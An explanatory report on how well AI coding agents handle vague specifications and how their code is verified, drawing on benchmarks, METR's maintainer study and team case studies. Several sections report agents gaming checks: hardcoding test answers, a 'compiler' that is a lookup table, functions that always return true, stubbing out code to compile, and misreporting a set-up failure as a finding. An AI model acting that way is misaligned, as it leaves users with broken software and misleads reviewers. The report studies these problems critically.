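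Three of these faults can make a capable agent fail because of a bad specification or test, while weak tests let a poor solution pass. The best models pass 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so if about 30 per cent are broken, those models must be passing some of the broken ones. Weak tests probably explain part of this. In other cases an agent may have guessed the unstated detail or remembered the original fix from its training data. Remembering an old fix would not help an agent implement a new shop's refund policy.

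The audit is also relevant to the clarification experiments, because Trinh and colleagues took their coding tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, in which OpenAI had earlier found serious flaws. Comparisons of the same task with and without information are more reliable than the absolute scores, because an unfair test will usually fail the agent both times. But if agents remember some of the fixes, removing information will seem less harmful than it is.

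### Working from a written specification

In spec-driven development, the agent or the user writes a specification before the agent writes any code, and the team can store it alongside the code with a record of every change. GitHub's Spec Kit is one of the most popular tools for this. It had about 107,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, when de Macedo (2026), in *From Prompt to Process*, counted them in May. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, describe its four steps:

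1. Specify: the agent turns the request into requirements and conditions for accepting the result. The shop's specification might say that customers can cancel any parcel that hasn't left, even if another has.
2. Plan: the agent decides how to build the feature and which files to change.
3. Tasks: the agent breaks the plan into an ordered checklist.
4. Implement: the agent works through the checklist and opens a pull request.

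A person can review the documents between steps. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) adds a final comparison of the code with the specification, after which the team corrects whichever is wrong.

People now produce these documents in large numbers because they are ordinary prose, which an agent can draft in minutes. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports 470,795 specification files in public GitHub projects, 92 per cent of them first added in 2026. In a sample from active projects, an estimated 78 per cent also contained details of how to build the software, often down to the names of functions. That fits the old argument that a full specification is already a program.

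Advocates report large gains. *Spec-Driven Development* mentions error reductions of up to 50 per cent, though it calls the research "nascent". *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) repeats a report that Spec Kit cut the time to prepare requirements, designs and test plans from about 12 hours to 15 minutes, but notes that nobody had independently confirmed it.

The controlled evidence is weaker. Taghavi and Bhavani had an agent build 32 features in five open-source projects, and another model scored the results from 1 to 5. Direct coding scored 3.46 and the full Spec Kit process scored 3.51, a negligible difference. Completed runs took about 24 minutes with Spec Kit and 14 without it, although the time limits also differed. Adding automatic checks of each Spec Kit document against the existing code raised the score to 3.66 and the time to 37 minutes.

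Even that last gain is doubtful. In blind comparisons of six pairs of pull requests, people preferred the version without the added checks 19 times and the version with them 8 times, with 33 ties. The agent's plans were approved automatically, so the experiment tested whether writing a specification helps the agent and left out any benefit from a person reading it.

*SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit. Agents had to rebuild 200 existing programs, using each program's documentation and a copy they could run but not inspect. In one version, a separate agent first tried out the program and wrote a specification of its behaviour. This raised the share of tests passed by 6.9 to 21.3 per cent across four models. A written record seems to help because agents lose track of what they have found. Without one, an agent listed all of a program's groups of functions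 early on, then left out six of them and failed 126 tests. The extra agent also had up to 1,000 turns of its own, so some of the gain may come from the additional work.

In that experiment the running program contained every answer, whereas the shop has no existing cancellation feature for an agent to try out.

Most of the 21 practitioners whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team reported on Reddit that working from specifications used two to three times as much text, took about twice as long, and "couldn't prove it improved the code". Most interviewees who used the tools, rather than made them, read their specifications only partly or left the review to other agents. That seems risky, because *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) examines four projects in which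 first reviews reported a problem serious enough to block the work in 15 of 20 artefacts.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit of writing a specification comes from people having to work out what they want. They propose a good test, which is to have people write a specification and then give it to only some of the agents. If the agents without it do equally well, the document itself matters little, and a specification that an agent writes and nobody reads is probably worth even less.

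### Prototypes and hidden gaps

Brooks's advice to build quick prototypes has some support. Several practitioners in the interviews built prototypes first when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted. In the Upwork conversations behind Li and colleagues' tasks, clients often revealed requirements that weren't in the original request. On average, 69 per cent of these came out in the first quarter of the conversation. Some of the rest were presumably reactions to early versions of the software.

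With coding agents, SDC's engineers could have built rough versions of the Los Angeles police system while they were struggling to specify it. Police staff could have tried these versions, and their complaints might have settled the requirements sooner.

However, a plausible guess can hide that a decision was needed. A programmer who got stuck on half-shipped orders would probably have phoned the manager, and a CASE generator couldn't have produced the feature without a rule. An agent can choose a rule and carry on, and the manager sees a working page. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, GPT models mostly acted on wrong assumptions without detecting that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes detected that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

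Prototypes work best for decisions that users can see. A manager will immediately notice a confusing cancellation page, but will discover the rule for half-shipped orders only by trying to cancel one, and may never learn which customer records the agent used. For less visible decisions, users would need the explanation of assumptions that Rich and Waters wanted. None of these experiments gave real users a working first version and let them correct it, so nobody knows how many gaps prototypes would expose.

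### How far the problem has eased

Unclear specifications are a much smaller obstacle than they were in the 1980s for users who know what they want, because an agent can fill in many of the missing details itself and, if told to ask questions, can get much of the rest from the user.

In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna still failed 51 of the 100 jobs after questioning the client. With complete requirements it failed 25, so roughly half of those 51 failures came from things it hadn't learned or understood. The share for GLM-5.3 Flash was similar, at 32 of 61. Stronger models should do better, but real clients will often give worse answers than the simulated one, which had a complete and consistent answer to everything.

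The tests are much less informative about the other defects. Only Trinh and colleagues planted contradictions, and none of the clarification experiments had a user who was confidently wrong or who hadn't decided. Agents will probably get better at noticing gaps, since training for it already works, but that may not speed up the decisions, as it didn't at SDC.

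## Tests of whether code that passes its checks is good enough

In most of the experiments with unclear specifications, an agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests. Employers also need code that their programmers can maintain and that works when customers use it in ways the tests didn't cover. Researchers have therefore asked experts to judge code that had passed its tests, and have written extra tests that the agents couldn't see.

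### What a test suite misses

A test compares a program's result with the correct answer, which is often difficult to find. Testers call this the test oracle problem. The tax on a $50 order is easy to work out, but nobody knows next month's sales when testing a program that forecasts them.

Even with a perfect oracle, a test suite covers only a sample of the inputs a program will receive. Suppose the refund depends on ten yes-or-no facts about an order, such as whether the customer used a gift card, a discount code or express delivery. That makes 2^10, or 1,024, kinds of order, and a suite of 50 tests covers at most 5 per cent of them. Programmers pick the 50 with some care, so the sample is better than a random one, but it contains only cases they thought of.

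Passing tests is also weak evidence of good design. An agent could copy the refund rule into the website, the phone app and the warehouse program, and every test would pass. If the manager changed the rule a year later, a programmer might update two copies and miss the third. Someone who read the code would probably notice the duplication.

Some tests can't detect the fault they seem meant to catch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' attempts to make programs faster. Agents changed tests in more than a third of these, but only one fix in nine included a test of speed. The tests that maintainers merged usually also passed on the old, slow code. Such tests can help show that a fix broke nothing, but not that it made anything faster. Of 30 merged fixes that the researchers measured more closely, 8 made the program slower at one of three workload sizes, and 14 changed its behaviour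 in a way the pull request didn't mention.

Test suites also need upkeep. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) found that pull requests made with agents were less likely than human ones to modify or delete existing tests. Someone will deal with a test that fails because it contradicts a new rule, but a test that no longer checks anything useful can keep passing for years. The paper recommends that reviewers make sure a modified test still contains an assertion, the line that compares the result with the expected answer. Deleting that line is an easy way to make a failing test pass.

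### Maintainers judge code that passed

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers, who decide which changes go into an open-source project, would accept agents' code that had passed its tests. METR recruited four maintainers: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library; one from Sphinx, a documentation generator; and one from pytest, a testing tool. The maintainers judged 296 pull requests that agents had written for problems in SWE-bench Verified.

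The agents used five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an agent had written each change. The maintainers either accepted the change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason.

Competent maintainers sometimes disagree about the same code, so METR also measured how often they would reject good work. It had them review 47 human-written pull requests that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68 per cent. METR then divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34 per cent would become an adjusted rate of 50 per cent.

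After this correction, the merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the correction, the gap was about 35 points.

The correction may be too small. The human changes were already part of the projects, so the maintainers may have recognised some of them and accepted them for that reason. If they would have accepted only 55 per cent of unfamiliar human changes, a raw acceptance rate of 34 per cent for the agents would be corrected to 62 per cent instead of 50. On the other hand, METR favoured the agents by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests.

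METR also counted every change that failed the grader as one a maintainer would refuse. Mismatched tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro would make that unfair, but when maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes for 27 problems, they found only one problem where the grader had rejected a valid fix.

The maintainers refused changes for three main reasons:

- Poor code quality: the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards.
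- Damage elsewhere: the change fixed the reported problem but broke other code.
- Failure of the core function: the change didn't properly fix the problem, although it had passed the tests.

The proportions varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where its code passed without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. Agents can probably correct many code-quality faults if they have a project's standards in writing.

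These were small jobs, with the original human fixes changing about 17 lines on average. Even so, a model's 50% time horizon depended heavily on who or what judged its code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes when the automatic grader judged its code and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did.

It is much less clear whether the gap between pass rates and merge rates was growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than pass rates, but the difference was barely distinguishable from chance. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

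METR did not conclude that agents could not write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. The results also come from only three projects. The gap was widest for pytest, at 43 points, but pytest had a single maintainer, whose standards may have been unusually strict.

### Newer models and stricter standards

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's study with the models of late 2026. The nearest equivalent is *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and listed the criteria a solution must meet before they would merge it. A solution that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score depends on which criteria it meets, since some count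 more than others.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 (%) | Score on version 1.1 (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3 | 43.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

These scores are not merge rates. Since no solution can score more than 100, at least 45.5 per cent of Opus 5.5's solutions must have met all the blocking criteria, and the true share may be much higher. The tasks are also much harder than METR's, so the scores don't show whether agents have closed the gap that METR measured.

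Version 2.0 has stricter criteria than version 1.1 and requires bigger changes, with 89 per cent more lines in the developers' own solutions. The best two models scored about 10 points lower on version 2.0, while the other four scored 19 to 27 points lower.

Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning requirements that nobody stated but an agent could infer from the request and the codebase. Suppose the shop's website and phone app both refund the delivery charge twice, but the manager reports the bug only on the website. An agent that fixes only the website has done what the manager asked, and a test of the reported bug will pass, but a good programmer would have checked the app too.

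The benchmark also shows that human approval is an imperfect test of whether code is correct. In 80 per cent of the tasks, the developers settled on a solution that differs from the change the project originally merged. Their reviews often found subtle cases that the original change had missed, and an agent found a security hole in one of the original changes.

Ordinary tests can easily miss security flaws, because an insecure program usually works well for honest users. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* gives results for one of the newest models. SecPass measures whether the code is secure, and FuncPass whether it works. If every solution that counted as secure also worked, about 43 per cent of the working solutions were insecure. Fable 5.2 was much faster and cheaper than Fable 5.1, but its code was no more secure. Endor Labs sells tools for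 securing AI-written code, so it has an interest in finding such problems.

### Epoch AI grades models on its own work

Tests are even less useful for work that needs taste or judgment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, asked whether models could do its staff's jobs to the standard it expects of employees. In October, in the first round to include several models, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, one attempt per task and no human help.

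*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, meeting 65 per cent of the criteria on which Epoch would assess an employee. A manager would still have rejected every one of the outputs or sent it back for revision. A score of 100 per cent would mean that a model could take over the task.

The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. The code ran and would probably have passed a test, so catching the mistake required someone to ask whether the result made sense.

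In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer versions, and again none of the six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, which is worrying in a model that is supposed to check other models.

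Epoch's staff wrote the criteria and graded the work by hand, so another employer might have been more lenient. There are few tasks, and only some involve programming. But the standard is achievable. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

Paying clients seem to be at least as demanding. The Remote Labor Index covers freelance projects in many fields, including architecture, video and web apps, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. According to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index first appeared. Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, which still left about five projects in six below the professional standard.

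### How many accepted changes are unsound

A team that merges everything that passes its tests will merge some changes that an expert would refuse. Let N be the number of changes that agents attempt, p the share that pass, and r the share of passing changes that an expert would refuse. The team merges N × p changes, and an expert would refuse N × p × r of them. The table uses r = 50 per cent, roughly METR's result, and a more optimistic 20 per cent. The other numbers are only examples.

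| Case | Attempted | Pass rate | Experts would refuse | Merged | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 60% | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| Agents pass more tests | 100 | 90% | 50% | 90 | 45 |
| Passing code is also better | 100 | 90% | 20% | 90 | 18 |
| Same agents, five times the work | 500 | 90% | 20% | 450 | 90 |

The proportion of merged code that is unsound depends only on r, not on the pass rate. If agents get better only at passing tests, the team merges more bad changes. Even a large improvement in quality can leave the codebase with more bad changes if the agents also do much more work, as the bottom row shows.

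A reviewer who caught 80 per cent of the unsound changes and rejected no sound ones would accept 36 changes at the starting point, 6 of them unsound, and 378 in the last case, 18 of them unsound. The unsound share of accepted changes would fall from 17 per cent to under 5, but the reviewer would have to read 450 changes instead of 60. Verification could therefore become a bottleneck even as agents improve.

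"Unsound" covers everything from clumsy style to a broken refund. If a third of the refusals were for real malfunctions, the starting point would still include 10 broken changes.

### Passing tests without doing the task

An agent can also pass the tests by writing code that fits them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers commonly train models on programming tasks by rewarding code that passes tests, which reinforces whatever behaviour earned the reward, whether or not the code was good. In everyday use, the agent also keeps working until the tests pass, and it can usually read them.

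Suppose the shop's tests check refunds on orders of $20, $50 and $75. An agent could write a function that recognises these three amounts and returns the expected refunds. It could also change those expected values in the tests, or delete the assertions. Perhaps more commonly, it could write code that handles each tested feature separately but fails when a customer uses two together.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much this matters on 30 large tasks, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents received a specification and a set of visible tests, each of which covered one feature. Hidden tests then combined the same features, without adding any requirements. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test did both in one query. The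 gap is

Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents' programs passed nearly all the visible tests. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the pass rate on hidden tests was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower, whichever of three methods the researchers used to choose between its successive versions. Gaps were wider on bigger programs, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

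One agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of the test inputs and their correct outputs. Giving agents more steps did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which is probably too strong. As *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out, code that passes visible tests and fails hidden ones may just contain an honest mistake. A program with separately built features that don't work together looks more like poor engineering than cheating. *Countdown-Code* instead counts only confirmed cheating, as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. It leaves out solutions that fail them because a model too weak to pass anything would otherwise appear perfectly honest. Developers need to separate cheating from mistakes to know which behaviour to discourage in training, but the shop's customers get the wrong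 refund in both cases.

Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, so the models of late 2026 may well do better than those of the spring. But a team can't safely assume that a model that behaved well in one test will behave well in its own codebase. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text-based games and found that how often a model exploited one kind of loophole did not predict how often it exploited another. These were games rather than programming tasks, so the rates themselves don't apply to coding.

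Agents can also pass a test by reproducing a published fix from their training data. Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions from its results for this reason.

Hiding some tests from agents prevents them from writing code to fit those tests, and StrongDM does something similar with hidden scenarios. Hidden tests still cover only a sample of cases, and someone still has to determine the right answers.

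### What a proof adds

A proof can cover every possible input. The programmer or agent writes the program, a formal specification in logic, and an argument that the program always meets the specification. A separate program, the proof checker, then checks every step of the argument. Languages for this include Dafny and Lean.

Suppose the shop wants to be sure that it never refunds more than a customer paid. The formal specification might be

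for every order o: 0 ≤ refund(o) ≤ paid(o)

Fifty tests could check this rule on 50 orders, but a proof establishes it for every order. A function that recognised only the tested amounts could pass the tests, but it couldn't be proved correct, because the proof must also cover untested amounts such as $51.37. When the checker rejects a step in the proof, the agent gets an error message and tries again, as it does after a failed test.

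Checking a proof takes little human effort, but writing one used to take so much that few companies tried. The best models now write machine-checked proofs well, which makes proving code correct practical for much more software. Deciding what to prove is still difficult, because a program that has been proved correct can be wrong in at least three ways.

**The specification is too weak.** A function that always refunds $0 satisfies the rule above, and an agent could prove this in a line or two. The specification also has to define when the shop owes money.

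**The specification contains the wrong rule.** Suppose the agent writes a fuller version:

- if no parcel of order o has left, refund(o) = paid(o)
- if any parcel has left, refund(o) = 0

A customer orders a book for $30 and a lamp for $20, then cancels the lamp after the book has shipped. The program refunds nothing, as specified, and the proof that it meets the specification is valid. But the manager wanted the customer to get $20 back. Tests based on the same misreading of the manager's intent would pass too, so in this case the proof only makes it more certain that the program matches a mistaken specification.

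**The specification describes too little of the system.** A customer cancels a $50 order that hasn't shipped, presses "cancel" again, and receives two $50 refunds. Both satisfy the rule that no refund may exceed the amount paid. To exclude the bug, the specification has to limit the total refunded on the order. Someone has to think of that limit, just as a reviewer reading the code would.

Proofs also depend on assumptions about everything outside the program, such as how the payment company responds to a request. An agent trying to finish its task can add a convenient assumption or weaken the specification until the proof succeeds, so a person needs to read the assumptions and the specification. These are usually much shorter than the program, but they are written in a language that few managers can read.

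### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Checking code now takes little effort wherever a machine can identify the right answer. An agent can write hundreds of tests in an afternoon and run them after every change. When it converts an old program to a new language, it can run both versions on millions of inputs and investigate every difference. This is another reason to expect agents to take over conversion work before new applications, as Fujitsu's factory did. With a good formal specification, agents can also prove that the code meets it.

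People still have to decide what the right answer is when it isn't recorded anywhere. They also have to judge whether new code fits the rest of the system, whether it solves the problem behind the request, and whether a surprising result is a discovery or a mistake in the set-up. Models will probably take over more of this work, as Epoch's chart-making task suggests, but the evidence from late 2026 is that they often don't meet an expert's standard on the first attempt.

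SDC's figures illustrate what this division could mean for a whole project. Automating coding and mechanical checks might remove all 20 units of coding and half of the 40 units of testing. The total would fall from 100 to 60, a speed-up of 1.67. If the agents' extra output then doubled the checking that needs judgment, from 20 to 40, the total would be 80 and the speed-up only 1.25, the same as from removing the coding work alone.

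## Reports from teams that let agents write nearly all the code

When agents write more code than people can read, a team has to decide what to trust instead of a full human review. Several teams have published accounts of working this way. They differ in what they used as the specification, how they checked the code, what people still examined, and which outcomes they reported.

### StrongDM's hidden scenarios

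StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's systems and data. In July 2025, three people there formed a team that would write no code by hand. McCarthy (2026), one of the three, gives the team's two main rules in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: people must not write code or review it. The engineers gave agents written specifications, and the agents worked from these without further conversation.

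Ordinary tests were a poor check because the agents engaged in reward hacking, for example by writing a function that always returns "true". The team therefore turned to scenarios, which describe a user carrying out a whole task, and often kept them outside the codebase, where the coding agents couldn't see them. For example, a scenario might have a company dismiss an employee, who should then lose access to its files within a minute.

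StrongDM's software has AI components of its own, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. Instead of a simple pass or fail, the team uses a score it calls satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

Suppose the team runs each of 100 scenarios 50 times. If the dismissed employee keeps access in all 50 runs and everything else works, satisfaction is 99 per cent, but no customer should buy the product. The LLM that judges the runs can also inflate the score by approving bad ones. If 90 per cent of runs are really satisfactory, and the LLM approves all of those plus half of the rest, the score will be about 95 per cent however many runs the team adds.

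The team wanted to run thousands of scenarios an hour, more than the outside services its product connects to would have allowed. So agents built replicas of six of them, including Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which manages logins. Willison, who had visited the team, explained in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (2026) that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. The replicas also had to work with commonly used code libraries. This was a good check, because programmers had written those libraries to connect to the real services. A replica can still lack behaviour that neither the documentation nor the libraries reveal, and it goes out of date when the service changes.

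Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* calls the arrangement circular, because the same kind of technology writes the code and judges it, and both may miss the same fault. The objection is strong, especially as Epoch AI found that models rated their own work above better work by people. Scenarios written by people would help, but McCarthy's account includes a tool for curating "synthetic" scenarios, so agents probably drafted some of them. The article also says that nobody knows who would be liable for a fault that no person had seen, and that customers have no standard for deciding whether a satisfaction score is high enough.

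Willison thought security software was the last thing a team would build from unreviewed code. He also worried about the price. McCarthy recommended spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer, or about $20,000 a month, on tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for.

The team had working demonstrations within three months, but McCarthy published no satisfaction scores, defect counts or results from customers. The account offers useful ideas about testing but almost no evidence of the software's quality.

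### DocAble's growing layer of checks

James Davis, a software engineering researcher at Purdue University, built DocAble, a system for making documents accessible, in about 20 weeks of full-time work. *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (Davis, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) reports that six to eight agents worked on it in parallel and made about 200 commits (saved changes to the code) a day. By the end, the project had about 540,000 lines of product code and 1.6 million lines of supporting material, including tests, models, documentation and tools for controlling the agents.

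That is about 21,400 lines a day over 100 working days. At 500 lines an hour, Davis would have needed 43 hours to read each day's code, not counting lines that agents wrote and later deleted. He could not review everything himself, and quality declined as the system grew.

Davis responded by turning judgments he kept having to make into models and automatic checks. In the online shop, for example, a model might be the same diagram of an order's states that a CASE generator would have turned into code. Here agents write the code, and a check can block any change that allows a shipped order to be cancelled if the diagram doesn't include that step. Davis and colleagues call the approach MAGE, after the paper's title. One of its main ideas is that a rule in a prompt or a document is only guidance until something can stop a change that breaks it.

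DocAble had 85 lines of supporting material for every 100 lines of product code after the prototype, 368 at the peak and about 300 in the mature system. The number of lint files, which scan code for known kinds of mistake, rose from 0 to 747. In 208 commits, a bug fix came with a lint meant to catch the bug if it returned.

About three quarters of the codebase was therefore not the product. Checking didn't necessarily take three quarters of Davis's effort, because agents wrote most of the material and a line of documentation takes less work than a line of difficult code. But even with agents writing the code, he evidently had more to do than design. As the product grew, he needed a second, larger body of material to keep it under control, and somebody has to maintain that too.

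The checks helped reduce drift between the models and the code. Over nine rounds of modelling, the share of the implementation missing from the models fell from 56 per cent to about 8 per cent. Checks also caught six cases of a known kind of mismatch, which did not recur in the next 56 features. This is better evidence on drift than anything in the CASE studies, though it covers only mismatches a program can detect.

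Davis also tried having agents improve the checks on their own work. They reliably suggested small refinements but rarely major changes, so he still made the larger decisions. In accounts from six companies, including Spotify and Cloudflare, people also kept the important decisions wherever no adequate automatic check existed. At Docker, for instance, separate agents write and review the code, but people decide whether to merge it.

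The published results describe the codebase rather than how well DocAble serves its users. Davis and colleagues say their evidence can't establish that MAGE works better than other methods.

### OpenAI's million lines

A team at OpenAI started with an empty codebase in August 2025 and had Codex, the company's coding agent, write everything in it. Five months later the codebase had about a million lines, from some 1,500 merged pull requests. The product had hundreds of users inside the company and a few testers outside it. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, estimated that doing the work by hand would have taken ten times as long, but no second team built the product that way for comparison.

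The specification consisted of prompts and a growing set of documents in the codebase. A single large instruction file had failed, partly because it crowded out the task and partly because nobody kept it up to date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that listed where to find everything else. Decisions engineers made in chat also had to go into these documents, because the agents had no other way to find them.

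Agents also did most of the checking. Codex could start its own copy of the app, click through it, read the logs and record videos of the app before and after fixing a bug. It then asked other agents for reviews and revised its work until they approved it. Automatic checks enforced rules about which layers of the program could depend on which others. People could review pull requests but didn't have to.

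Each engineer was responsible for about 3.5 pull requests a day. They averaged at least 650 lines each, so reading them all at 500 lines an hour would have taken more than four and a half hours a day. But the bottleneck Lopopolo mentions was that people had too little time to test the product. The team dealt with it by making more of the app's behaviour visible to the agents.

The engineers also spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop". Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the codebase, including bad ones. When the clean-up grew too large for them, they wrote their standards as mechanical rules and had agents regularly look for violations. An engineer could approve most of the resulting fixes in under a minute.

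Lopopolo admits that the team doesn't know how well the structure of such a codebase will hold up over years. He also warns that the results depend heavily on the tools the team built and may not transfer to teams that haven't made a similar investment. Another article called *Harness Engineering*, on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, welcomes the account but argues that such tools should direct people's attention to where it matters most and need not aim to remove it.

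### Bun's rewrite in 11 days

Bun is a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory explicitly, and mistakes with memory kept causing crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In May 2026 Sumner used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, as Sumner (2026) recounts in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had bought Bun five months earlier. The work went roughly as follows:

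1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions up as a guide.
2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 agents at a time translated the 1,448 files. Two other agents reviewed each change. They saw none of the first agent's reasoning and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.
4. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked through the failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

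When agents had to make the code compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. He didn't repair the empty functions by hand.

Bun already had more than 60,000 tests, which were written in TypeScript and could test either version. On Linux, they make nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner read the guide, watched the agents' output, made sure no tests were being skipped, and compared much of the old and new code side by side. He did not read all the million lines the change added.

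The AI use before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner reported 19 regressions (things that worked before the rewrite but broke after it), and the team had fixed them all by July. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the old code performed a necessary step inside an assertion. Rust omits that kind of assertion from released versions, so the step ran in the developers' version but not in the released one. In another case, an agent had left a temporary number in place, so large projects ran into a limit 30 times lower than before. The new version also fixed 128 old bugs.

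Sumner merged the code at the end of the 11 days, but it took another 14 weeks to reach users of the stable version. In July, Lockwood's *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026) noted that there was still no release and that the $165,000 left out the cost of the computers that ran the tests and of later work by Anthropic's staff. Lockwood suggested that the real cost might be approaching $800,000, but this estimate assumed that the project was still spending $10,000 a day. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* listed a series of missed release dates.

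The stable version came out on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also contained many new features and fixed over 2,900 issues, so the rewrite may not explain the whole delay. The rewrite had already worked well enough for at least one large product, Claude Code, which had run on it since June. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the Claude Code program.

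Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from the project's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July. By August, Piirainen put the project's total at over 5,000. Some of these were probably duplicates or abandoned attempts, but agents were proposing changes faster than the project was accepting or rejecting them. We would expect such a backlog from a verification bottleneck, and it grew even though the project had an unusually thorough test suite.

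### GitHub's rewrite, one piece at a time

GitHub rewrote the program that runs its Copilot agents from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, wrote that a rewrite of this size had not been affordable before agents. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, reported that it took about $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's time, compared with Toub's estimate of a year or two for a whole team.

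Bun's agents translated everything at once, while GitHub replaced one component at a time over 14.5 weeks. Downie (2026) reports in *Making the migration affordable* that the work took 128 pull requests and that the existing end-to-end tests ran against the new code throughout. If a new component failed, the team would know roughly where to look. GitHub also shipped 135 releases during the migration, so users never had to wait months for a finished version.

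GitHub advertised its rewrite of the Copilot runtime in Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, considers this true only in a narrow sense, since colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other languages. He adds that no person read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) also describes both automated tests and human review. In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new version ran at least three times faster.

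### Why a rewrite is easier to check

With a rewrite, the aim fits in one line:

new(x) = old(x) for every input x that matters

The old program therefore serves as both the specification and the test oracle. If the online shop already had a cancellation feature, an agent could find out what happens to a half-shipped order by cancelling one. The manager would have decided what should happen years ago, or a programmer would have done so without telling anyone, and customers would have got used to it.

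The old tests also existed before the agents started, so they can't contain an agent's own misunderstanding of a feature.

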